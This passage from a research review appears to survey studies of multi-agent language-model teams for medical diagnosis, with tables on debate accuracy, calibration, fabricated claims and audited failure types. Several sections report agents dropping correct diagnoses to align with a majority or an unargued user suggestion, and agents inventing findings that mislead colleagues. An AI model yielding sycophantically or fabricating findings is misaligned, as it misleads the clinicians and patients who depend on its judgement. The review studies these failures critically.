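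Those percentages correspond to about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones, because far more answers were right than wrong. Adopting the new answers would therefore have lowered accuracy, even if the replacements for the 12 wrong answers had all been correct. The changes were more useful as a warning, since about a third of the answers that changed had been wrong, compared with 13% of all the unanimous answers. A challenger whose revisions lower accuracy could still help a doctor decide which diagnoses to review, although this test would have missed 88 of the 100 errors.

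### Shared answers without shared reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. Wang and Yang describe three agents that all recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give mutually exclusive accounts of how it works. At least two must be wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

To measure this, Wang and Yang had three copies of a model debate each question for one round. Their software splits the explanation from each agent that chose the majority answer into steps. It then matches each step with the closest one in another agent's explanation. One program scores how similar the two steps are in meaning, and another flags pairs that contradict each other. The main experiment used Qwen 2.5 72B on 500 questions from MedQA and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which includes reasoning written by experts. Each cell gives the figure before debate,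 then after it.

| Measure | MedQA | MedThink-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Matched steps that contradict each other | 10.4%, 3.5% | 14.4%, 5.4% |
| Average similarity of matched steps | 0.801, 0.787 | 0.801, 0.769 |
| Questions on which no two agents agree | 0.4%, 15.2% | 5.6%, 14.2% |

After debate, the explanations contained fewer visible contradictions but were less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. Debate left accuracy almost unchanged.

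The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the calculation excludes questions on which no two agents agreed. If every step on those questions were contradictory, an extreme assumption, debate would have produced more contradictions than separate voting. The loss of similarity was small on MedQA, where a score combining similarity and contradictions was about the same after debate as with separate voting. The loss was clearer on MedThink-Bench, and larger still when the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 MedThink-Bench questions with Llama 3.3 70B.

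Less similar reasoning isn't necessarily worse. In the invented case, one agent might diagnose embolism from the knee operation and another from the fast pulse. Their agreement would be more reassuring than if both had used the same finding, but Wang and Yang classify such "complementary reasoning" as a severe failure. Medically trained raters' judgments also correlated only weakly with the combined score (0.26 over 50 pairs of explanations). The explanations after debate covered fewer of the points in the experts' reasoning than those from separate voting, by 8.6 percentage points, which is a stronger reason for concern.

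The rise in questions without a majority seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that consultation makes agents more unanimous. Formatting may explain part of the difference, because after debate some agents wrote no reasoning steps that the software could extract. A stricter format reduced the share of MedQA questions without a majority to 0.4%.

In that format, each agent has to state a claim, name the medical fact behind it and say whether it agrees with a specific claim by another agent. Average similarity after debate rose to 0.91 on both sets of questions. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with ordinary debate for Qwen and 6 points lower for Llama, though neither difference was statistically significant. For each protocol, Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct MedQA answers with the least similar reasoning, and found contradictory facts behind 2 of them after ordinary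 debate and 12 after the structured version. Because agents had to name those facts, a doctor could check them, whereas vague prose might have hidden the conflict.

### False statements in the explanation

A correct diagnosis can come with a false explanation, and a doctor may act on the explanation. Jang and colleagues therefore counted false and unsupported statements separately from task performance. They compared a single agent with three kinds of team:

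- a panel of three specialists, whose moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support
- a debate in which three agents exchange answers for two rounds and another agent writes the final answer
- a hierarchy in which three agents propose answers, three more revise them, and one writes the final answer

Each system ran on four models in turn: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the very small Llama-3.2-3B. The three tasks, each with 200 items, were answering exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in summaries of hospital stays.

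Another model, Google's Gemma 4, split every explanation into single claims and checked each one. On the exam questions, it counted a claim as a contradiction if the reference explanation or a library of medical texts refuted it, and as a fabrication if neither source could support or refute it. Some "fabrications" are therefore probably true statements that the library doesn't cover. The table shows the share of exam-question claims in either category for the best and worst of the four models.

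| Model | Single agent | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7% | 32.6% | 35.1% | 32.5% |

Across all models and tasks, a team scored better on the task than the single agent in 23 of 36 comparisons. The rate of false or unsupported claims changed clearly in only 12. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two clear changes, so most of the 12 are probably real.

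Discussion could also reduce one kind of false statement while increasing the other. When DeepSeek worked as a panel on the exam questions, contradictions, which a doctor could refute with a textbook, fell from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims, but fabrications, which a doctor could not check, rose from 14.7% to 17.4%.

Which model wrote the final answer mattered much more than the number of agents. Going from three agents to seven had little effect, but when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer from the Llama agents' proposals, contradictions on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4% of claims. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the team offered no advantage over it.

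Jang and colleagues suspected that a team helps only if its model can revise its own work. To test this, they gave each model a list of the false statements that Gemma had found in that model's explanation and asked for a new answer. On exam questions, the list included the reference text that Gemma had checked each statement against. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradictions by 53% and its fabrications by 33%. DeepSeek also reduced both. Qwen3-32B reduced only contradictions, by 19%, and Llama-3.2-3B did not measurably improve on either.

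The order of the models roughly matches the effect of teamwork, but four models are too few to establish the cause. The improvements may also look larger than they are, because the researchers asked for rewrites only where the first answer contained errors, and a second attempt without any list would probably have removed some of those errors. This makes Llama-3.2-3B's failure more striking. It still made about as many false statements with the relevant facts in its prompt, so missing knowledge was not its only problem.

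### Systems that report better calibration

Some teams of agents do produce confidence scores that match their accuracy better. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) combined four specialist agents with a check on each agent's reasoning. For each agent, the model writes four questions about the facts in the agent's explanation and answers them twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The more often the two answers differ, the more the system lowers that agent's confidence. It then merges the specialists' answers by a weighted vote.

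The main test used 250 MedQA questions on which the specialists had disagreed. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

| Version | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.899 | 0.355 | 57.4 |
| One specialist with checks | 54.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 | 55.6 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.905 | 0.336 | 58.7 |
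| Four specialists with checks | 59.2% | 0.569 | 0.091 | 63.0 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the checks, and adding specialists without checks made little difference. The specialists never read one another's answers, so the result supports checking and voting more than it supports discussion.

Much of the calibration gain came from lower confidence. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.57 would have given a calibration error of only about 0.02, but it would not have helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures how well confidence makes that distinction, rose by less than 6 points. Martinez also used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

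*When Agents Disagree* (Bhoyar, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, describes a system that retrieves evidence and proposes diagnoses, has an adversarial critic challenge them, and verifies the result in a separate step. Bhoyar reports that the system had a lower Brier score, a lower calibration error and fewer unsupported claims than a general model and a medically trained one, with no loss of accuracy.

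This is the most direct evidence that a challenger can improve calibration, but it is weak. The project's abstract gives the direction of each change but not its size or the number of cases. The comparison also combines the effects of retrieval, criticism and verification, so the critic may have contributed little. Among other sources, the system searches a set of explanations of MedQA answers, and MedQA is one of the tests. Unless Bhoyar removed the explanations of the test questions, the system could have looked up some of the answers.

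New information about the patient can improve calibration without a second agent. *MedClarify* chose follow-up questions that would best separate the possible diagnoses and updated its probabilities after each reply. Its calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for a simpler system that also held a multi-turn conversation.

### Where the doubt goes

Experiments outside medicine suggest that debate can reduce the difference between an agent's confidence in right and wrong answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds and state their confidence. In a control condition, each copy revised its own answers without seeing the others'. On hard university-level questions, Qwen2.5-7B was on average 4.2 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones after revising alone, but only 1.4 points more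 confident after debate. Two other models showed the same pattern.

The gap shrank about as much, to 0.7 points for Qwen, when the copies instead read reasoning about unrelated problems. Reading extra text of any kind may therefore have been enough to shrink it, without peer pressure. Debate didn't consistently make the agents more overconfident overall, partly because they were already extremely confident. After debate, Qwen's average confidence on these questions was 95%, but only 60% of its answers were right.

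An agent defending a position may become more certain as opposition continues. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models held 60 debates on policy questions and privately rated their chances of winning. Their average estimate rose from 73% to 83% over three rounds, although only one side can win a debate. A proposer told to defend its diagnosis, as in Almasoud's experiment, might do the same, and its growing confidence would then be a poor guide for the judge.

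The judge can still benefit from hearing both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate. They worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in the comparison condition, consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. These judges were people assessing public controversies, so the result may not apply to a language model choosing a diagnosis.

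Medical consultation reduced the models' doubt, much of it in cases where doubt was justified. The evidence for this is strong for exam questions and open models, because Nguyen and colleagues found the effect with every model and in both languages. A critic that must always object seems to have the opposite effect, adding doubt about correct diagnoses. The evidence for that is less direct, because Almasoud recorded which diagnosis the judge chose but not how confident the judge was.

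Checking an agent's claims, as Martinez did, lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. This helps when a model is far too confident, but it only slightly improves the choice of cases to refer to a doctor. Contrary evidence from a search lowered confidence more selectively, but most of the errors that all the agents agreed on still went undetected.

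## How correct diagnoses are lost: transcripts and experiments on influence

A team can lose a correct diagnosis during the discussion, when the agent that holds it changes its answer. It can also lose the diagnosis afterwards, when the agent that writes the final answer chooses a different one, as Almasoud's judge did in at least 51 cases. Transcripts of the agents' messages show when the diagnosis disappeared, but they are weaker evidence of why. An agent that drops embolism after reading two arguments for pneumonia may have been persuaded by them, or it may have answered differently on a second attempt even without them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one thing, such as how agreeable the agents are, and compare the results.

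### Ten kinds of failure in the transcripts

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* tested six team designs, including MedAgents, MDAgents and ColaCare, on three sets of written medical questions and three sets of questions about medical images. The researchers saved 3,600 transcripts and used 720 to draw up a list of failures. GPT-5.2 read each of the 720 alongside the correct answer, labeled the mistakes it found in how the agents worked together, and quoted the evidence. Two clinical experts then merged these labels into ten types.

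To check the list, two experts separately read 360 other transcripts. They reported no failures missing from the list, and their agreement on the ten types averaged 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, then checked for the ten types at fixed points in 14,400 further runs.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views without adding or correcting anything | 98.4% |
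| A specialist agent offers only general medical knowledge | 42.7% |
| The final decision relies on an agent's title or style instead of the case | 28.8% |
| An agent's specialty does not suit the question | 22.7% |
| The team contradicts its own earlier conclusion | 18.5% |
| An agent misreads the case or invents a finding | 16.6% |
| Agents leave incompatible claims unresolved | 9.3% |
| The final decision overlooks conflicting reasons for the same answer | 5.5% |
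| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |
| An agent ignores the image or avoids the question | 4.6% |

(The figure for unsuitable specialties covers only designs that choose their own specialists, and the figure for self-contradiction covers only cases with more than one round to compare.)

Clinical experts checked Gemini's labels at 200 points where it had reported a failure and 200 where it had not. They rejected 48 of the reported failures and found 6 that it had missed. Gemini was least accurate on failure types that require clinical judgement. Its score for detecting specialists who offered only general knowledge implies that the experts confirmed 12 of 20 reports and found no missed cases, so the 42.7% is probably too high.

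The most common failure, agents repeating an answer, is the least informative because it appears in 98% of cases and so cannot explain why only some of them end in errors. Repeating a correct answer also does little harm. The 5.1% rate of overridden minorities is a closer measure of how often correct diagnoses were lost. The teams were wrong in about 27% of cases, so overridden minorities could account for at most about a fifth of their errors.

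Some failures became more common in later rounds. A wrong majority overrode a correct minority in about 4% of first summaries, but in 17 to 19% of summaries and decisions in the second and third rounds. Reliance on titles rose from 35% of first summaries to 69% of third summaries. The researchers suggest that the summarising agent increasingly treats earlier discussion as if someone had already checked it. However, several of these designs stop once the agents agree, so later rounds contain mostly disputed cases. Harder cases could produce the same increases even if further discussion had no effect.

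In one transcript, an agent chose the correct answer about a pathology image but described a label in the picture as a surgical clamp. Later agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer. In another, a radiologist agent correctly saw that the ventricles were enlarged, but the summary followed two colleagues who considered them normal. In a third, about a CT scan of the pelvis, the summarising agent followed the radiologist against two colleagues without checking the scan. Giving the radiologist's title more weight would have saved the correct answer about the ventricles, but it would also have reinforced the summarising agent's unchecked trust in the CT case.

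### Accuracy of the audited teams

The researchers also gave the same questions to each model alone and asked for a direct answer. They used 100 questions from each of the six sets and four models per set. The table shows the totals.

| System | Written questions | Image questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.8% | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| ColaCare | 69.9% | 78.7% | 74.3% |
| Multi-Agent Conversation | 68.6% | 80.1% | 74.3% |
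| MDAgents | 68.5% | 79.6% | 74.0% |
| ReConcile | 68.7% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| MedAgents | 69.6% | 77.0% | 73.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | 64.9% | 75.5% | 70.2% |

Five of the six teams finished within one percentage point of the single model, although they used more computation. The sixth, HealthcareAgent, scored 3.5 points below the single model. Its three safety reviewers check a first analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors, and another agent then writes the final answer. The reviewers may have raised unfounded doubts, but the totals do not show how much of the loss came from them and how much from the final agent.

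Results for individual models varied more. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the hard MedXpertQA questions rose from 33% alone to 41% in the ColaCare team setup. GPT-5.2 scored 77% alone on PubMedQA and between 67% and 72% in the six team setups. With only 100 questions in each comparison, luck could explain many of these differences. All six GPT-5.2 teams were also compared with the same solo score, so a lucky solo run would have made every team look worse.

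### Two discussions about kidney injury

Lee, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes*, tested a group of Llama-3-70B agents on 420 real hospital notes. The agents read the patient's symptoms and measurements, but not the doctor's assessment, and had to decide whether the patient had heart failure, acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) or sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). A manager agent chose five specialists, who voted separately. If fewer than four agreed, they read one another's reasoning and voted again, for up to three rounds. If fewer than four still agreed, the manager could appoint a new team of specialists.

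The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.502 for the team and 0.493 for a single model reasoning step by step. Of 1,260 yes-or-no decisions, the team got 900 right and the single model got 894. The average number of rounds ranged from 1.06 to 1.21, so the first vote usually settled the decision without discussion. The results therefore mainly compare one answer with a vote of five.

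Lee and colleagues published some of the discussions that did take place. In one that helped, a patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, had risen from 1.3 to 1.4 mg/dL. The single model diagnosed acute kidney injury, and the team's kidney specialist did too at first. An internal medicine agent pointed out that the rise was below both thresholds in the usual definition, 0.3 mg/dL and 50%. The kidney specialist then changed its vote to no, which matched the reference answer.

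Discussion led to a wrong diagnosis for another patient, whose creatinine had fallen from 1.3 to 1.0. The single model's answer was no kidney injury, again matching the reference answer. The team's heart specialist agent initially gave the same answer, citing the usual definition. Three other agents pointed to the patient's low urine output and to the creatinine, which they described as high. The heart specialist then changed its answer "to align with the majority opinion", and the team wrongly diagnosed kidney injury.

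In both discussions, an agent read its colleagues' reasoning and switched to their answer. The kidney specialist gained a rule it had not applied. The heart specialist had already stated the rule about creatinine, so ignorance of that rule cannot explain why it switched.

The reference answers may be wrong, though. Doctors can also diagnose acute kidney injury when urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, or about 720 mL a day for a person who weighs 60 kg. The notes give 430 mL in 24 hours for the first patient and 310 mL for the second. If those totals are complete, the colleagues' concern about urine output was reasonable, and the discussion that seemed to help may have removed a correct diagnosis.

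*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a discussion in which agents considered evidence as well as one another's opinions. The system produces this evidence by editing details of a case and measuring how each edit changes the probability of a diagnosis. After discussing it, a lung specialist agent stopped treating the breathing problems as a lung disease and settled on the correct diagnosis, fluid in the lungs caused by an injury to the nervous system. This is one selected case, so it cannot show how often such evidence prevents a mistaken change.

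### Whether clinicians can spot the loss

A doctor who reads the transcript may not notice that the agents have dropped a good diagnosis. *Within the MDT Room* interviewed eight clinicians after they tried a debate system on rare-disease cases. All eight had trouble tracking what each agent concluded, how its conclusion changed and which evidence supported it. One said they could not match evidence to a diagnosis "unless I reconstruct the reasoning myself".

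Seven of the eight also found disagreements hard to spot. A cardiologist said that in a real meeting a dissenting doctor interrupts, whereas the system placed conflicting views in neighbouring paragraphs without marking the conflict. Another clinician said that by the time they noticed a misread test result, the agent had based several suggestions on it.

The researchers then built a display that links each agent's claims to the patient's findings and lists disagreements separately. Twelve clinicians compared it with an ordinary transcript. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding of how agents used evidence at 5.8 with the display and 3.9 with the transcript. For identifying conflicts, the ratings were 5.6 and 3.3. Confidence in the diagnosis hardly differed (5.7 with the display and 5.4 with the transcript). Because these ratings are the clinicians' impressions, they cannot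 establish whether the display would help doctors catch more errors. Any agreement the display showed after discussion would also be a weak warning signal, given what Nguyen and colleagues found.

### Suggestions that come without evidence

The most direct medical experiment on influence uses a simulated user instead of other agents. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams), and difficult cases from journals of the American Medical Association. A model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the user proposed another wrong answer and asked whether it would stick or switch. This continued until the model switched or no wrong answers remained. The user gave no arguments, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

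Each cell in the table gives accuracy when the model saw all the options together, then the share of questions on which it chose the correct answer and kept it to the end.

| Model | MedQA | Journal cases | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5%, 89.8% | 78.5%, 76.2% | 84.0%, 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5%, 80.0% | 69.2%, 52.5% | 81.0%, 70.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72.4%, 70.8% | 61.3%, 60.2% | 68.8%, 63.6% |
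| Llama-3.1 70B | 73.6%, 56.3% | 67.2%, 37.8% | 73.8%, 56.7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 70.2%, 5.9% | 60.7%, 12.8% | 70.3%, 13.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4%, 41.0% | 52.5%, 38.9% | 59.3%, 42.0% |

The averages overstate how easily a typical model gives up a correct answer. Qwen-3 32B and two smaller Qwen-3 models had almost identical results, close to those of a coin toss at every step, which would preserve the correct answer 6.25% of the time over four choices and 12.5% over three. They may have had trouble with the test's format. Without them, the average drop is 7 to 10 percentage points instead of 14 to 17.

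Social pressure may not explain all of the remaining drop. Each additional question gives a model another chance to make a mistake, even if it has no tendency to please the user. If a model chose correctly between two answers 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get four such choices all right only 81% of the time. The experiment shows that presenting the options in sequence lowers most models' scores, but it doesn't show that a tendency to agree with the user is the cause.

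In another version, the model first had to reject a wrong answer by choosing "none of the above". The user then proposed either the correct answer or another wrong one. On MedQA, the models accepted the correct suggestion 66% of the time and the wrong one 36% of the time. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 93% and 4%. Guo and colleagues say many models show "blind switching", accepting good and bad suggestions about equally often. That description fits the three unusual Qwen-3 models, but most of the larger models accepted the correct suggestion clearly more often than the wrong one.

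A challenger that names pneumonia without new evidence resembles this user. Llama-3.1 70B's results suggest that naming a wrong diagnosis, even with no argument, could lead a model to abandon some correct ones. GPT-5.2 was much more resistant, so the risk may be smaller with current models, at least when the wrong answer comes without an argument.

*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* tested how people influence a whole team of agents by intervening where the agents' reasoning seemed easiest to sway. Correct interventions raised diagnostic accuracy by up to 40%, while incorrect or biased ones lowered it by up to 6%. These are maximum effects, so the typical difference may be smaller. A person can also supply information that all the agents lack.

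### Stronger and weaker partners

Some of the clearest experiments on how agents influence one another come from outside medicine. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) combined three models of different ability: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Three agents answered each question, read one another's reasoning for two rounds, and then voted. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), with 100 from each in five repeated runs. Each cell gives majority-vote accuracy before and after debate.

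| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6%, 74.8% | 81.4%, 82.2% | 94.0%, 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0%, 58.6% | 61.6%, 57.8% | 87.6%, 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4%, 39.4% | 33.6%, 24.4% | 43.6%, 46.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6%, 72.4% | 82.8%, 80.8% | 93.4%, 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4%, 59.4% | 65.8%, 58.8% | 90.2%, 87.8% |
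| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2%, 50.2% | 51.8%, 43.6% | 82.6%, 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6%, 65.4% | 57.8%, 63.4% | 86.8%, 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the study's 30 comparisons, which covered ten teams on three subjects. More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. When two Llama agents and one Mistral agent debated the common-sense questions, accuracy fell by 8 points, so debate must have replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one on at least 8 of every 100 questions.

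A weak partner did not always make debate harmful. The team with one of each model gained 5.6 points on general knowledge, but its score of 63.4% was still far below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. The team with two GPT agents and one Mistral agent lost at most 2.2 points, so chance may explain some of its losses.

Wynn and colleagues also found that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. They see this as a sign of social influence. But a question that every other agent gets wrong is often hard, and the lone right answer may have been a lucky guess. The agent might have changed it even without reading the others' answers. To reduce social influence, the researchers told the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

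### Making agents more or less agreeable

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) measured it in debates on common-sense questions and difficult general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro). Neither set of questions was specifically medical. Teams of two or three agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B or both.

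When the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, they often failed to agree on the correct answer. Two Qwen agents failed on 63% of these questions in MMLU-Pro and 82% of those testing common sense. Three Qwen agents failed on 32% and 43%. These figures include debates that ended in disagreement, so they do not measure how often every agent ended up wrong.

GPT-5-mini then scored each agent's sycophancy, meaning how far it had echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Across the common-sense debates, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers (1 would be a perfect correlation). The two measures overlap, however, because switching from a right answer to another agent's wrong one raises both.

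The researchers therefore also changed the agents' behaviour directly, with eight prompts ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Across 45 combinations of these prompts, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the common-sense questions, with the lowest score when both were peacemakers. Without these prompts, they scored 83.6%. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations in any test was 5.9 percentage points, on MMLU-Pro.

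Agreeableness therefore affects accuracy, but much less than a correlation of 0.90 might suggest. Comparing the best and worst of dozens of combinations also exaggerates the effect. Perhaps the prompts changed the agents' tone more than their readiness to change their answers. The best teams often mixed agreeable and stubborn agents, and changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

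Some explanations for lost diagnoses are now much better supported than others. In the table, "controlled change" means that researchers altered the supposed cause and compared the results.

| Proposed cause | Controlled change | Reading of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| An agreeable agent yields to a wrong majority | Yao and colleagues, outside medicine, with a small effect | Lee and colleagues, in medicine |
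| A weaker partner misleads a stronger agent | Wynn and colleagues, outside medicine, with mixed results | None here |
| A suggestion without evidence dislodges a right answer | Guo and colleagues, on medical questions, with a simulated user | None here |
| A critic that must object misleads the judge | Almasoud, in medicine | Almasoud, in medicine |
| One agent's invented finding misleads the others | None here | *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* |
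| The final agent trusts a title instead of the case | None here | *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* |

The last two causes would be easy to test. Researchers could insert a false finding into one agent's message and count how often the team's answer changes. They could also swap the titles "radiologist" and "surgeon" without changing the messages, then check whether the final answer follows the title.

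### The reply that the rules are at fault

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that debate fails when its rules reward the wrong behaviour. (A different group created the Multi-Agent Conversation framework.) Their evidence also comes from outside medicine.

In competitive debate, each agent succeeds by persuading the judge, whether or not its answer is right. Chen and colleagues model this as "cheap talk", a game in which players can send any message, true or false, without penalty. They prove that the game always has an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing about the correct answer from the messages, and neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone. Competition therefore cannot guarantee improvement, although it can help in some cases. In consensus-seeking debate, agents succeed by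 agreeing, so they may drop a disagreement that would have led the judge to the right answer.

Chen and colleagues propose collaborative debate as an alternative. The agents debate only if their first answers differ. Each agent adds evidence the other missed, accepts correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own claims and states its confidence. Software checks that the agents' quotations match the source.

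The main test asked two agents and a judge to decide whether GPT-4's answers to earlier tasks contained mistakes. The score, F2, combines the share of mistakes found with the share of warnings that were correct, and gives more weight to finding mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the averages over ten runs were:

| Method | F2 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
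| Competitive debate | 62.1 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |

The models and questions stayed the same, so the rules caused the large loss in competitive debate. The evidence that collaboration beats consensus is weaker, because F2 favours a system that gives many warnings. In a separate single run on mathematics problems, the published scores imply that collaborative debate found every mistake but more than a third of its warnings were false. Average F1, which weights missed mistakes and false warnings equally, was 76.3 for collaborative debate, 76.1 for consensus-seeking debate and 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone over the three tasks in that run.

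The reply addresses the objection that debate does better only because it uses more computation. Voting over the two models' answers levelled off at an F2 of about 82, even with 28 calls to the models, while collaborative debate reached 86.3 in the single run. However, collaborative debate did not always make up for a weaker partner. When GPT-4o-mini debated with Mistral Small, the team averaged 79.4 over ten runs, below the 81.0 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

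The argument fits several of the medical results. Almasoud's proposer had to defend its diagnosis and the challenger had to attack it, as in competitive debate. MedAgents revises its report until every expert approves, which rewards consensus. Riccio and colleagues' Challenger comes closer to collaboration because it describes a gap in the reasoning without arguing for a diagnosis of its own. For the woman with chest pain, a collaborative challenger could point out the fever and the shadow and also mention that a clot can cause both.

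That would require the challenger to have learned what a clot can cause. In Chen and colleagues' main test, the debaters were different models that often made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. Cooperative rules would help less where all the debaters lack the same facts.
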